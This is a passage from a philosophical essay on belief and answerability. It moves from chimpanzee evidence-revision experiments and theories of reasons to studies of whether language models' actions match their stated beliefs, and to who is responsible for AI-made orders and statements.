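Several experiments on apes provide evidence of this kind. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, had chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which held food, and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The animals were more likely to accept it if they hadn't seen where the food went. They behaved as if they knew they were guessing, although they may only have judged that the cup they had chosen was less likely to contain food. According to *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes given equally strong but conflicting clues look for more information, starting with the place they had originally favoured.

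In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues went further by giving chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda grounds to distrust a clue they had already acted on. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the paper's description of the first two experiments.

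In the first experiment, an experimenter shook one of two boxes so that it rattled, and the chimpanzee chose a box. The experimenter then turned the other box round to show its contents through a glass pane, and the chimpanzee chose again. On other trials the two clues came in the opposite order. In the second experiment, the weaker clue was traces of food behind a box and the stronger was a rattle. In both experiments, the chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weaker clue came first.

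The chimpanzees therefore followed the sight of food over a rattle, but a rattle over traces of food. This suggests that they weren't just following sounds or the latest clue, although the first rattle was made by a piece of wood and the second by a plastic capsule of peanuts. Some trials ended after one clue and one choice, and the chimpanzee got whatever was in the box it had chosen. Since it could never tell whether its first choice would count, it had a reason to take that choice seriously.

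*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, reports that 15 chimpanzees took part in these two experiments. If the order of the clues had made no difference, results this lopsided would have occurred less than once in a thousand times (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52).

Two more experiments tested whether the chimpanzees kept track of more than the best clue. In the first, the experimenters gave them a strong clue about one of three boxes, a weak clue about another and none about the third. When the experimenters took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they hadn't forgotten it. In the second, as ScienceAlert describes it, hearing the same piece of food rattle twice swayed them less than hearing a second piece drop into the box.

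The last experiment matters most for Davidson's argument. In *The evolution of rationality*, Krywko (2025) describes how a chimpanzee heard one box rattle, saw a trail of peanuts leading to another, and chose the first box. The experimenter then took a stone out of it and let the chimpanzee choose again. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed that it was a picture on a screen. In control trials, a leaf came out of the box instead of a stone, or the screen was clear.

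*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that 22 chimpanzees took part in this experiment. They switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect was about the same for sounds and sights. Krywko gives slightly different figures, reporting that 20 chimpanzees took part in all five experiments and followed the evidence about 80 per cent of the time. He also quotes Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, as saying that about 18 of the 20 showed the expected pattern.

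Philosophers call the stone an undermining defeater because it takes away the reason for thinking there is food in the box, without being a reason to think there is none. The leaf is a control, because a chimpanzee that avoided any box that something had come out of, or assumed that each box held only one thing, should have switched after the leaf too. But a leaf doesn't rattle, so food was still the best explanation of the noise.

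### Responding to reasons and thinking about them

These results are good evidence that chimpanzees respond to reasons, but it is less clear that they think of them as reasons. *McDowell on rational animals* (2010) reports John McDowell's distinction between responding to reasons and responding to reasons *as such*. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó 2023) illustrates the simpler capacity with a gazelle at a waterhole that hears a suspicious rustle in the bushes, stops believing that it is safe to drink there, and runs away. The rustle is the gazelle's reason, but the gazelle need not think of it as one. A person who ran away could ask herself afterwards whether the rustle had been a good enough reason.

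Melis and Monsó think that responding to undermining defeaters would be a key sign of the more demanding capacity. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, arguing that to respond to one, an animal must identify an earlier clue as its evidence and judge that the clue is likely to be misleading. Schleihauf interprets her results in the same way. She told ScienceAlert that the chimpanzees' changes of mind are evidence of reflective responsiveness to reasons, which means being aware of why one holds a belief.

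However, there is a simpler explanation. The chimpanzee may at first think that food made the noise, and later that a stone did. Both thoughts are about the box. Once nothing suggests that there is food in it, the chimpanzee has a reason to try the other box, and it doesn't need to think about its own belief or the basis for it. The control trials don't exclude this explanation, because a leaf still leaves food as the likely source of the noise. In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann rejects a related argument, which uses undermining defeaters to argue that only creatures with the concept of belief can respond to reasons at all.

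Christopher Krupenye, who did not take part in the study, agrees that the chimpanzees seem to reflect in some way. But he told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that he is agnostic about what they are thinking, since it is unclear how an animal without language would represent a proposition. Perhaps chimpanzees think mainly in pictures, but a chimpanzee that pictures an apple in a box that holds only a stone is still mistaken.

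Animals and small children did worse on a different test. Blakey and colleagues had 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs watch two people, each of whom acted on one of two screens. One person's actions reliably showed where a reward was, while the other's were right only half the time. Both people switched twice to a new kind of action, such as crouching or making a sound. A child or animal that had judged one person unreliable should have distrusted her new actions too. But the participants followed the unreliable person as willingly as the reliable one. They became less willing to follow either person as the trials went on.

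Two-year-olds have beliefs and can often express them in words, so their results show that a creature can fail such a test and still have beliefs. Passing one doesn't refute Davidson, since he could still say that the chimpanzees merely exchanged one expectation for another. But his doubt about whether an animal's mistake is really its own is much harder to sustain, because the chimpanzee wanted food, relied on a misleading sound, and changed its choice when it discovered what had made the sound.

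None of the chimpanzees had to give reasons for what it did. Schleihauf regards this as the main remaining difference between chimpanzees and people, and told Scientific American that "we give and ask for reasons".

### Asking why

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe suggests that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. If the woman's neighbour asks why she is taking an umbrella, "To keep dry" is such an answer. If he asks why she is humming and she says "I didn't realise I was", she rejects the question, and her humming was not intentional.

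Someone may also answer "For no particular reason". Anscombe doesn't count this as rejecting the question, any more than "None" rejects the question of how much money a person has in his pocket. O'Brien disagrees in *Actions and questions*, because "None" gives a quantity of money but "No reason" doesn't give a reason. A person who idly raises her hand and says this is correcting the assumption that she had a reason, just as someone asked "Why did you steal the tarts?" corrects an assumption by answering "I didn't steal the tarts!" O'Brien concludes that some intentional actions fail Anscombe's test. On her own account, people ask adults for reasons because adults have rational capacities and seldom act without seeing some point in what they do. She thinks this also explains why people ask about beliefs and preferences.

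O'Brien's objection is convincing against the test as a definition of intentional action, but it matters less for answerability. The person with her hand up understood the question and could correct the questioner, which a cat couldn't do. Anscombe allows that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, though she says that its movements can hardly be called an *expression* of intention. The question why the cat is creeping through the grass has a true answer, but somebody else has to give it. An agent can therefore act for a reason without being answerable to anyone for it.

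In papers including "Controlling Attitudes" (2006) and "Responsibility for Believing" (2008), the American philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that a belief embodies an answer to a question. Someone who believes that it will rain has settled for herself whether it will rain. Even if she never consciously considered the question, other people can therefore ask for the reasons she takes to settle it, just as they can ask for reasons for her actions.

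Some philosophers doubt that people are responsible for their beliefs, because nobody can choose what to believe. Offering someone a thousand pounds to believe that it will rain would give them a reason to want the belief, but no reason to think that it will rain. Hieronymi accepts that people can't believe things at will in this way, but she still holds them responsible for their beliefs, because what a person believes is what that person takes to be true.

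Her account also suggests a difference between beliefs and actions. If the woman says she has no particular reason for taking the umbrella, there may be nothing more to discuss. If she says she has no particular reason for thinking it will rain, her neighbour can fairly tell her that she shouldn't think so.

On this view, the woman is answerable for her belief as soon as she has it. Taking the umbrella reveals a belief she already had and gives other people an occasion to ask about it. If the neighbour asks "Why are you taking that?", she may say "Because it's going to rain". If he then asks "What made you think so?", she has to give the reasons she had when she picked up the umbrella. A forecast she saw only afterwards may be a good reason to expect rain, but it doesn't answer his question.

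Her reply, "It's going to rain", is an assertion, so it gives her a duty to defend the claim or withdraw it. The objector can say that she becomes answerable only then, but if that were so, nobody could ever be at fault for keeping quiet.

Whether a demand for reasons is fair also depends on who is making it. A stranger who cross-examines the woman about the weather isn't entitled to an answer. But suppose a bus driver reaches a bridge and turns round without a word. His passengers will be late because of something he believes about the bridge, so they are entitled to know what he believes and why. They are entitled to this even though he hasn't told them anything true or false, so premise (3) of the objection is wrong about answerability to others.

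The driver still has more freedom than a speaker would, because his silent act makes him answerable for whatever belief he actually acted on. He can say that he never thought the bridge was closed and only wanted to avoid the risk of getting stuck. If he had announced that it was closed, he would have had to defend that claim whether or not he believed it.

### Infants, dogs and people who do not speak

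The driver can talk, and perhaps the passengers' demand is fair only because he can. If so, a good part of the objection would still stand, since only someone who can answer in words would be answerable to others.

Wynn's infants seem to support him. An infant that expects two toys and sees one was wrong, but nobody is entitled to demand its reasons. However, an infant lacks more than words. Blakey and colleagues note that some philosophers tie rationality to being able to answer questions about why one believes something, which puts the threshold for rationality between the ages of five and seven. Children talk long before that, but a two-year-old who thinks the ball is under the bed may have nothing to say when her father asks why, and he may be asking mainly to teach her how to answer. Having words is therefore not enough to make someone answerable to others.

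The dog has a reason for thinking that the cat is up the oak, since it saw the cat run that way. Its owner can state this reason, but the dog cannot understand a request for it. Chimpanzees come somewhat closer to being answerable for their beliefs. In another experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a chimpanzee chose a location and a competitor then chose the other one. The chimpanzee changed its mind more often when it had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it had the strong evidence and the competitor had none. This is a weaker result than the others (p = .043), but it suggests that chimpanzees notice whether another animal's choice is based on evidence, though they don't ask one another what the evidence is.

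Many people who have lost their speech can still use language. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, almost completely paralysed by a stroke, dictated a book by blinking one eye. Severe aphasia is a better test of whether a person needs words to be answerable for a belief, because it can destroy the ability to form and understand sentences. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could still reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs.

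Suppose a man in this condition picks up an umbrella, and his wife points at it and raises her eyebrows. He points at a black cloud. She has asked for his reason and he has given it, both without words. If she shows him a picture of the sun in the newspaper's forecast, he can tap the barometer, which is falling. He couldn't defend a view about tax law this way, so he can answer for fewer of his beliefs than before, but he can still answer for his belief about the rain. So to be answerable to others, a person must be able to recognise a request for reasons and respond to it, though not necessarily in words.

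The objector may rightly reply that this man learned to give reasons when he still had language, and perhaps nobody could learn to do so without it. But it doesn't follow that someone who has learned to give reasons needs words for each answer.

If the man lost all ability to communicate, he would still have his reasons and might badly want to give them. His inability would excuse him for not answering, whereas the dog needs no excuse because it could never have answered.

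A person who refuses to speak has no excuse of this kind. If the bus driver ignores his passengers, he is still answerable for what he thought about the bridge, and they can also complain about his silence. Some refusals are justified, though. A woman suspected of breaking into a house may decline to tell the police why she thought it was empty, and many legal systems protect her right to say nothing. If the house belongs to her sister, the sister may reasonably feel owed an explanation. The suspect is able to answer both, but her sister has a stronger claim to an answer than the police do.

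### Answering and taking the blame

Someone can be answerable for a belief without being to blame for it. The bus driver may have turned round because the control room had radioed him that the bridge was under water. If the control room was mistaken, so was he, and his passengers can fairly ask what he was thinking. Once he tells them, they have no reason to blame him. People often avoid blame by giving a good answer, which would be impossible if only those already to blame had to answer.

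Blame may also be inappropriate when the answer is bad. A six-year-old who walks onto thin ice may explain that she thought it was safe because ducks were standing on it. It is fair to ask her why she thought so and sensible to correct her, but it would be harsh to punish her for not considering that she weighs much more than a duck.

People can also punish a creature that cannot explain itself. In 1386 a court at Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. Scolding a dog can change what it does next time, but it doesn't make the dog answerable for what it believed. When a dog bites a postman, the law in many places makes its owner pay, sometimes even if she had no reason to expect the bite. The dog may have mistaken the postman for a burglar, but only the owner can fairly be expected to explain herself, including why she thought it was safe to leave the gate open.

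## What the actions of an AI system commit it to

A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if she never told the dog to bite. Companies that let computer programs act for them are in a comparable position, except that a program may also produce sentences about what it is doing and why. Suppose a shop reorders its stock using a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text and is usually trained further to follow instructions. One night the model looks up the weather forecast and orders 400 umbrellas, without stating to anyone that it will rain. If the week stays dry, it isn't obvious that anyone was wrong about the weather, or who is responsible for the order.

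### Commands made of words

A language model typically acts by producing text that another program carries out. The order for the umbrellas might be a line with a product code and a quantity. This could seem to remove the problem of wordless behaviour, since the model would then do everything in words.

A simpler case suggests otherwise. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, a map of a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the map as text, wrote out its reasoning and ended with LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. A program then moved the model's marker one cell in that direction unless a wall blocked it.

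"LEFT" is an English word, but the model doesn't assert anything by producing it. If there is a wall on the left, the move fails, but nobody has received false information. The word isn't much of a command either, because the program that moves the marker only checks which of four strings of letters has arrived, whereas an officer who shouts "Fire!" relies on his soldiers to understand him. If the researchers had used the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the model could have made all the same moves.

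A passenger who presses "Return" on a ticket machine does something similar. She needs to know English to find the right button, but when she presses it she is choosing a ticket, not telling anyone anything. Producing LEFT also counts as non-linguistic behaviour, even though LEFT is a word, because its effect doesn't depend on anyone understanding it.

A single output can contain both an action and an utterance. If the shop's model emails a customer that her parcel has left the warehouse, the instruction to send the email is the action and the sentence in the email is the utterance. Only the sentence can be false, though the instruction can fail.

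The reasoning before LEFT is harder to classify. It may include the sentence "The cell on the left is free", which is true or false even though the model isn't telling anyone. The model doesn't need such sentences in order to move, since Okcu and colleagues also made it choose a direction straight from the map, before it had produced any reasoning. This is one reply to the objector, who could say that the move gets all its content from the sentences. Another is that a woman who mutters "rain again" as she picks up her umbrella doesn't turn picking it up into an utterance.

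### One degree of belief and sixteen answers

Whether a move shows a belief about the map depends on what a belief is. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from interpretationism, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman formulated it in 2025. On this view, a system's beliefs and desires are whatever predicts its actions well enough, assuming it is rational. The system need not have a brain or be conscious, and its sentences count only as more behaviour to predict.

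The definition leaves open how rational the system has to be. One test is whether a gambler could make a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that each look fair by the system's own forecasts but together lose it money whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-OSS-120B, which gave forecasts on 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. A gambler could have exploited contradictions among the forecasts to make an average profit of about 0.2 per cent of the money staked, and at least 1 per cent in six of the 100 cases. The forecasts were incoherent, though usually not by much. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's judgements break the rules of probability too, so an interpretationist who demanded perfect coherence would have to deny that people have beliefs.

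Smolin and Wilder ask instead whether one inferred degree of belief can predict many different responses. They tested a range of models in three settings. In the medical setting, the model reads a patient's details and decides whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the social setting, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and decides what to do about one suspect. In the scientific setting, it reads about two versions of a social-science experiment and predicts which produced the higher average result.

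Each setting had 500 cases, and the researchers asked the model for 16 outputs on each. Three were judgements of probability, which the model gave as a number, a range or a point on a scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of these presented four choices in three forms: as a probability above which to act, as a statement of how bad each of two kinds of error would be, and as a bet. For example, the researchers might tell the model that missing a case of the disease is four times as bad as an unnecessary test. If p is the probability of disease, the expected harm is 4p from not testing and 1 − p from testing. Testing is better when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one in five. A bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not is also worth taking when p is above one in five.

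Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs on a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, or that the suspect is the werewolf. For each yes-or-no decision, they relate z to the probability q that the model says yes:

log(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

Each of the 13 decisions has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together, α and β set the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β determines how sharply the probability of a yes changes around it. If the threshold is 0.2 and β is 4, the model will order a test about 4 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and about 90 per cent of the time when z is 0.3.

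The researchers fitted these numbers on some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is roughly how often they put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

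The predictions for the strongest models also held up when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three settings, or to two of the three forms of a choice, and applied it to the remaining one. This counts against the idea that a flexible formula was merely summarising the answers used to fit it.

The researchers also stated in the prompt how much each error mattered, which reduced the difficulty that action depends on both belief and desire. The neighbour doesn't know how much the woman minds getting wet, but the researchers knew how much a missed diagnosis was supposed to matter. This works only if the model follows the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in this respect, came close to the thresholds the prompts implied, while weaker models' thresholds were often higher when the same choice was presented as a bet.

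The experiment provides only limited evidence about action. No patient received or missed a test because of the answers, so the decisions are more like a woman saying whether she would take an umbrella than like her taking one. Each prompt also named the proposition in question, such as that a particular player is the werewolf, so the results, like Ramsey's gambles, concern only how strongly a system believes a given proposition.

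Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For example, a hospital's risk calculator computes one number for each patient and could easily produce all 16 outputs from it, with almost perfect concordance, but few people would say that it *thinks* the patient is ill. An interpretationist can accept that it does think so, or can say that it does too little for talk of belief to be worth having, as Davidson said of the heat-seeking missile. The second answer is more attractive, and it strengthens the case that language models have beliefs, since the same model handles kidneys, werewolves and experiments. But someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or a certain kind of internal state, has no reason to change their mind however good the predictions become.

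### When stated beliefs and choices come apart

Other researchers have compared what models report with what they choose, and found less agreement. For *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether any of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured a model's confidence either by asking for it or from the probability that the model would answer T (true) rather than F (false). They then told the model the market's implied probability and asked it to bet.

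A model that assigns an event a 60 per cent probability should bet on it if the market probability is 40 per cent, and against it if the market probability is 80 per cent. No model bet on the right side more than 79 per cent of the time, judged by its own stated or measured confidence. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time, although most of the models could bet correctly in simple cases, such as a fair coin.

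Random error is a poor explanation, because each model's bets were largely consistent when the researchers changed the goal it had to maximise. Perhaps some models backed whichever outcome they rated likelier and ignored the price, as inexperienced gamblers do. Such a model, if it gave an event a 60 per cent chance, would bet on it even when the market price implied 80 per cent. Its bets would depend on its degree of belief in a regular way, but not in the way that makes money.

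*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that makes no assumptions about a model's preferences. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and, in a separate run, diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the 30 per cent reflects everything the model has inferred from their records, those 40 should have the disease no more often than the other 60. If they have it more often, the model's diagnoses contained information that its stated probability left out.

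They applied this test to GPT-5 with little and with much reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks with 200 cases each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not. Predicting the condition from the probability and the decision together, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by about 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. The stated probabilities were therefore imperfect summaries of what guided the decisions, but fairly good ones for the stronger models.

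Moving in a grid is closer to ordinary action, because each move changes the model's situation. Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to detect from gpt-oss-20b's internal activity where its marker was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. Using these estimates, they define the belief-action gap as the difference in expected value between the best available move and the one the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

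The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the inferred values predicted the model's own moves poorly. On situations left out of the fitting, they picked the right direction 29 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with about 25 per cent for a random guess among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from a bad estimate of the model's goals. Three cases showed a more direct mismatch that doesn't depend on this estimate. In each, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction but chose to move that way.

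*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests a different relation between belief and behaviour, namely how well models predict their own role-play. Two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B played 50 invented people in a trust game. Each person started with $10 and chose how much to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. The researchers also asked the models how traits such as age or openness would affect the sums sent, and compared these predictions with the role-play. The median rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right, ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked. A model that predicts that older people will be generous and then plays them as stingy has misjudged its own performance, but it need not have acted against any belief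 about the game. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models act on what they believe.

These studies mostly don't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's. Concordance measures whether a model's choices go up and down with an inferred belief, not whether each choice is right given that belief. A model might take a two-to-one bet only when z is above 0.6, although the bet is worth taking whenever z is above one third. Its choices would order the cases perfectly, so it would score 1. But by Pal and colleagues' standard, it would act against its belief in every case between one third and 0.6. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models had thresholds that were wrong in roughly this way. They also tested newer models, none of which Pal and colleagues had used. Yamin and colleagues' results fit Smolin and Wilder's closely, which is less surprising because Wilder worked on both papers.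 In the strongest models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together.

Pal and colleagues take the elicited confidence to be what the model believes, and conclude from the mismatches that it often acts against its beliefs. An interpretationist would treat that confidence as one more output, which may be a bad measure of the belief if it predicts the bets badly. The same disagreement can arise about a man who says he trusts the ice but never steps on it.

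### Whether AI systems can assert anything

If a model has beliefs and aims in the interpretationist's sense, it also has rational commitments. For example, a model that moves left to get the key cannot consistently believe that the way is blocked. Commitments that an agent undertakes are owed to other people, and it is less clear that a program can have these just because it is predictable. Philosophers have discussed this question mainly in connection with what chatbots say.

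Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. People use chatbots because their output is often informative, and informing people is arguably its purpose. Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes, and a false sentence matters less in a story than in an answer. When someone challenges a claim, chatbots often defend it, explain it, or take it back.

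The experiments of Pal and colleagues bear on the last of these reasons. They told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A speaker with reasons for her claims should give way more readily when she is less sure. On a scale where 1 means a model always follows this pattern and −1 means it does the opposite, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.04 by one measure of confidence, and on one set of questions it scored −0.89, so it tended to abandon the answers it was surest of. Some models therefore appear to withdraw claims for a reason, while others simply give in when challenged.

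Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that models with suitable further training may meet the first requirement but fail the second. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, keeping track of a speaker's reliability isn't enough to sanction her, even if she is sensitive to this. Losing credibility must also be *bad for* her. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its users' loss of trust, but they can't sanction it, because it has no interests they could harm.

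The thermometer is a good reason to want a further condition, but it is harder to say whether language models fail it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. An interpretationist might say that the shop's model cares about keeping the shelves full, since attributing that concern to it predicts what it orders. Keeping them full would be harder if suppliers stopped believing its messages, so losing credibility would be bad for the model in a thin sense. Whether that sense is enough depends on whether being disposed to pursue a goal amounts to caring about it.

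Williams and Bayne look for a position between assertion and mere noise. They reject fictionalism, which Mallory (2023) defends in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On that view, chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless and people only make believe that they mean something. Drawing on how children come to make assertions, Williams and Bayne propose a category of proto-assertion for borderline cases, which includes chatbots. This fits the mixed evidence, but it doesn't settle what a customer may demand when a proto-assertion is false. When a two-year-old says the wrong thing, people correct her, and they turn to her parents if it matters.

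Another proposal is that chatbots assert things on behalf of someone else. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares them to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She makes the request, but her father is responsible for it. Williams and Bayne object that such cases normally have a clear principal, here the father. The comparison seems not to fit a chatbot that answers a question about medieval bridges, since nobody at the company that runs it had a claim to make about them.

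Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also argues that proxies cannot fill the gap. An assertion gives a particular listener a claim on a particular speaker, and with a chatbot there seems to be nobody the listener has a claim on. The best candidate, he says, is the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take the stricter view that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. This seems too strong, since a reliable thermometer gives people good reason to wear a coat whether or not anyone vouches for it. But someone who relies on the thermometer treats its reading as evidence, as the stranger by the lake treats the sight of a woman crossing the ice.

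### What carries over from speech to action

LEFT fails Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement because the word's function in the grid is to move the marker, not to describe anything. The order for umbrellas fails it too, since its function isn't to describe anything either. Even if the defenders of chatbot assertion are right and Butlin and Viebahn are wrong, neither action presents a proposition as true, so neither makes anyone responsible for defending one.

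The requirement of sanctions concerns responsibility to others, so it does not affect whether a system can be mistaken. If the model orders umbrellas because it expects rain, and the week is dry, then it was wrong about the weather in the way that Malcolm's dog was wrong about the cat, provided that it has beliefs at all. This would be true even if nobody could sanction it.

The requirement also applies to acts that would create obligations without words. In the experiment with the marbles, a look from the puppet's operator gave children a reason to complain when their partner let them down. A robot with expressive eyebrows might create the same expectation, and children might well protest if it let them down. But if nothing is bad for the robot, they can't hold it to anything, just as they couldn't if it had said "Let's cooperate". A system therefore can't take on a commitment of its own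 more easily by acting than by speaking.

To be answerable to others, an agent must also be able to recognise a request for reasons and respond. A man with severe aphasia can do this by pointing at a cloud, and a language model can do it far more fluently. But if the shop's manager asks the model why it ordered 400 umbrellas, its answer may give a possible reason for such an order rather than the actual one. Yamin and colleagues found that a model's decisions can reflect information missing from the probability it gives when asked, so its account of a decision may leave out part of what produced it.

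In the grid world, there is good evidence that the model's written reasoning influenced its choices. When Okcu and colleagues combined one map with part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move from that other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move on the map only 0.13 to 0.17. A model can therefore be led to act on reasons that don't fit its situation. Inserting a single sentence that recommended another direction was often enough to change its choice. Someone who wants to know the model's reasons would do better to read what it wrote before it acted than to rely on what it writes afterwards.

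### The model, the run and the character

It is also unclear what would have the commitments. A language model in the narrow sense consists of its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A company can run the same weights thousands of times at once. Each run is an instance, which consists of the weights and the text the run has received and produced so far.

The weights are a poor candidate for the agent that an AI system's actions commit. If one instance agrees to pay £5 for an umbrella and another refuses to pay more than £4, neither instance is inconsistent, but the weights would be committed to both positions. The weights also need not contain a record of either exchange, in which case the next instance would know of neither.

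Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong to the model or the instance. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Responses that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than those that followed different reasoning. Instances of one model therefore share much of what they believe, but they can come to different conclusions about the same patient.

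This suggests that rational commitments belong mainly to instances, since an instance considers the evidence and chooses a plan. It also affects how to interpret some of the mismatches. Okcu and colleagues asked about the walls in separate runs from the ones that produced the moves, so no single instance both reported the wall and walked into it. Yamin and colleagues likewise asked for probabilities and decisions separately. If the two runs count as two agents, they disagreed with each other, and neither contradicted itself. The results still reveal a defect in the model, because a reliable one would not give different verdicts on the same map, but the defect is more like disagreement among an office's staff than like a woman saying the ice is safe and avoiding it.

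Instances may be too short-lived to keep a commitment, though. An instance that agrees to a March delivery may end long before March. In the grid world, each step was a separate run with no record of earlier moves. Together the steps look like one agent fetching the key in order to open the door, but each run had to work out the plan again from the map.

Some philosophers propose an intermediate bearer of commitments, the persona, a character that a model plays. A persona can last longer than an instance, since a new run can take up the same name, manner and instructions. But it is even less able to owe anyone anything. When one of the invented people in the trust game sends $6 to a partner, nobody has given away $6, just as an actor who signs a contract on stage is not bound by it. If a shop introduces its model to customers as "Anna" and Anna accepts an order, the customer has a real claim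 against the shop, because the shop put Anna forward to deal with its customers.

### Orders that nobody has read

American contract law holds whoever uses a program responsible for what it does, so it doesn't need to decide between the weights, the instance and the character. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that almost every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as, roughly, an automated means of starting an action or responding to a message without review by a person. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Although the Act calls the program an agent, the official commentary treats it as a tool and the person who employs it as responsible for the results.

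So if the supplier's program accepts the order, the shop normally has to pay for 400 umbrellas that nobody there decided to buy. This goes further than *Brogden*, in which the railway's own staff ordered the coal. The shop intended only to let the program place orders, and that general decision substitutes for an intention to buy these umbrellas. This is fair because the shop benefits from the program and can limit its spending, while the supplier can't see how the program works.

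The rule helps less when a court needs to know what a party believed. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of the other's mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. This makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, since its behaviour reflects what its author had in mind. But nobody who trained or installed the shop's model had any thought about this week's rain. A court could look at the reasoning that the instance wrote down, though that would treat the program as more than a tool.

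Companies can also be liable for statements their programs produce. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. This fills only part of Löhr's gap. The passenger had someone to complain to and got his money, and the airline could correct the false statement as well as pay for it. But the airline had no reasons of its own for making the statement, because no employee had ever thought it was true.

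The gap is smaller for actions. The shop owes the supplier money and can pay him as well as anyone could. He has no complaint about the weather, because nobody told him it would rain. The shop's manager may still want to know what the order was based on. If she asks the model the next morning, a new instance will probably answer, and without a record of the night's work, it can't tell her any more than a colleague who wasn't there. If the record shows that the model read the forecast for the wrong town, she has found a mistake about the weather that nobody at the shop made, but the shop still has to pay for the order.
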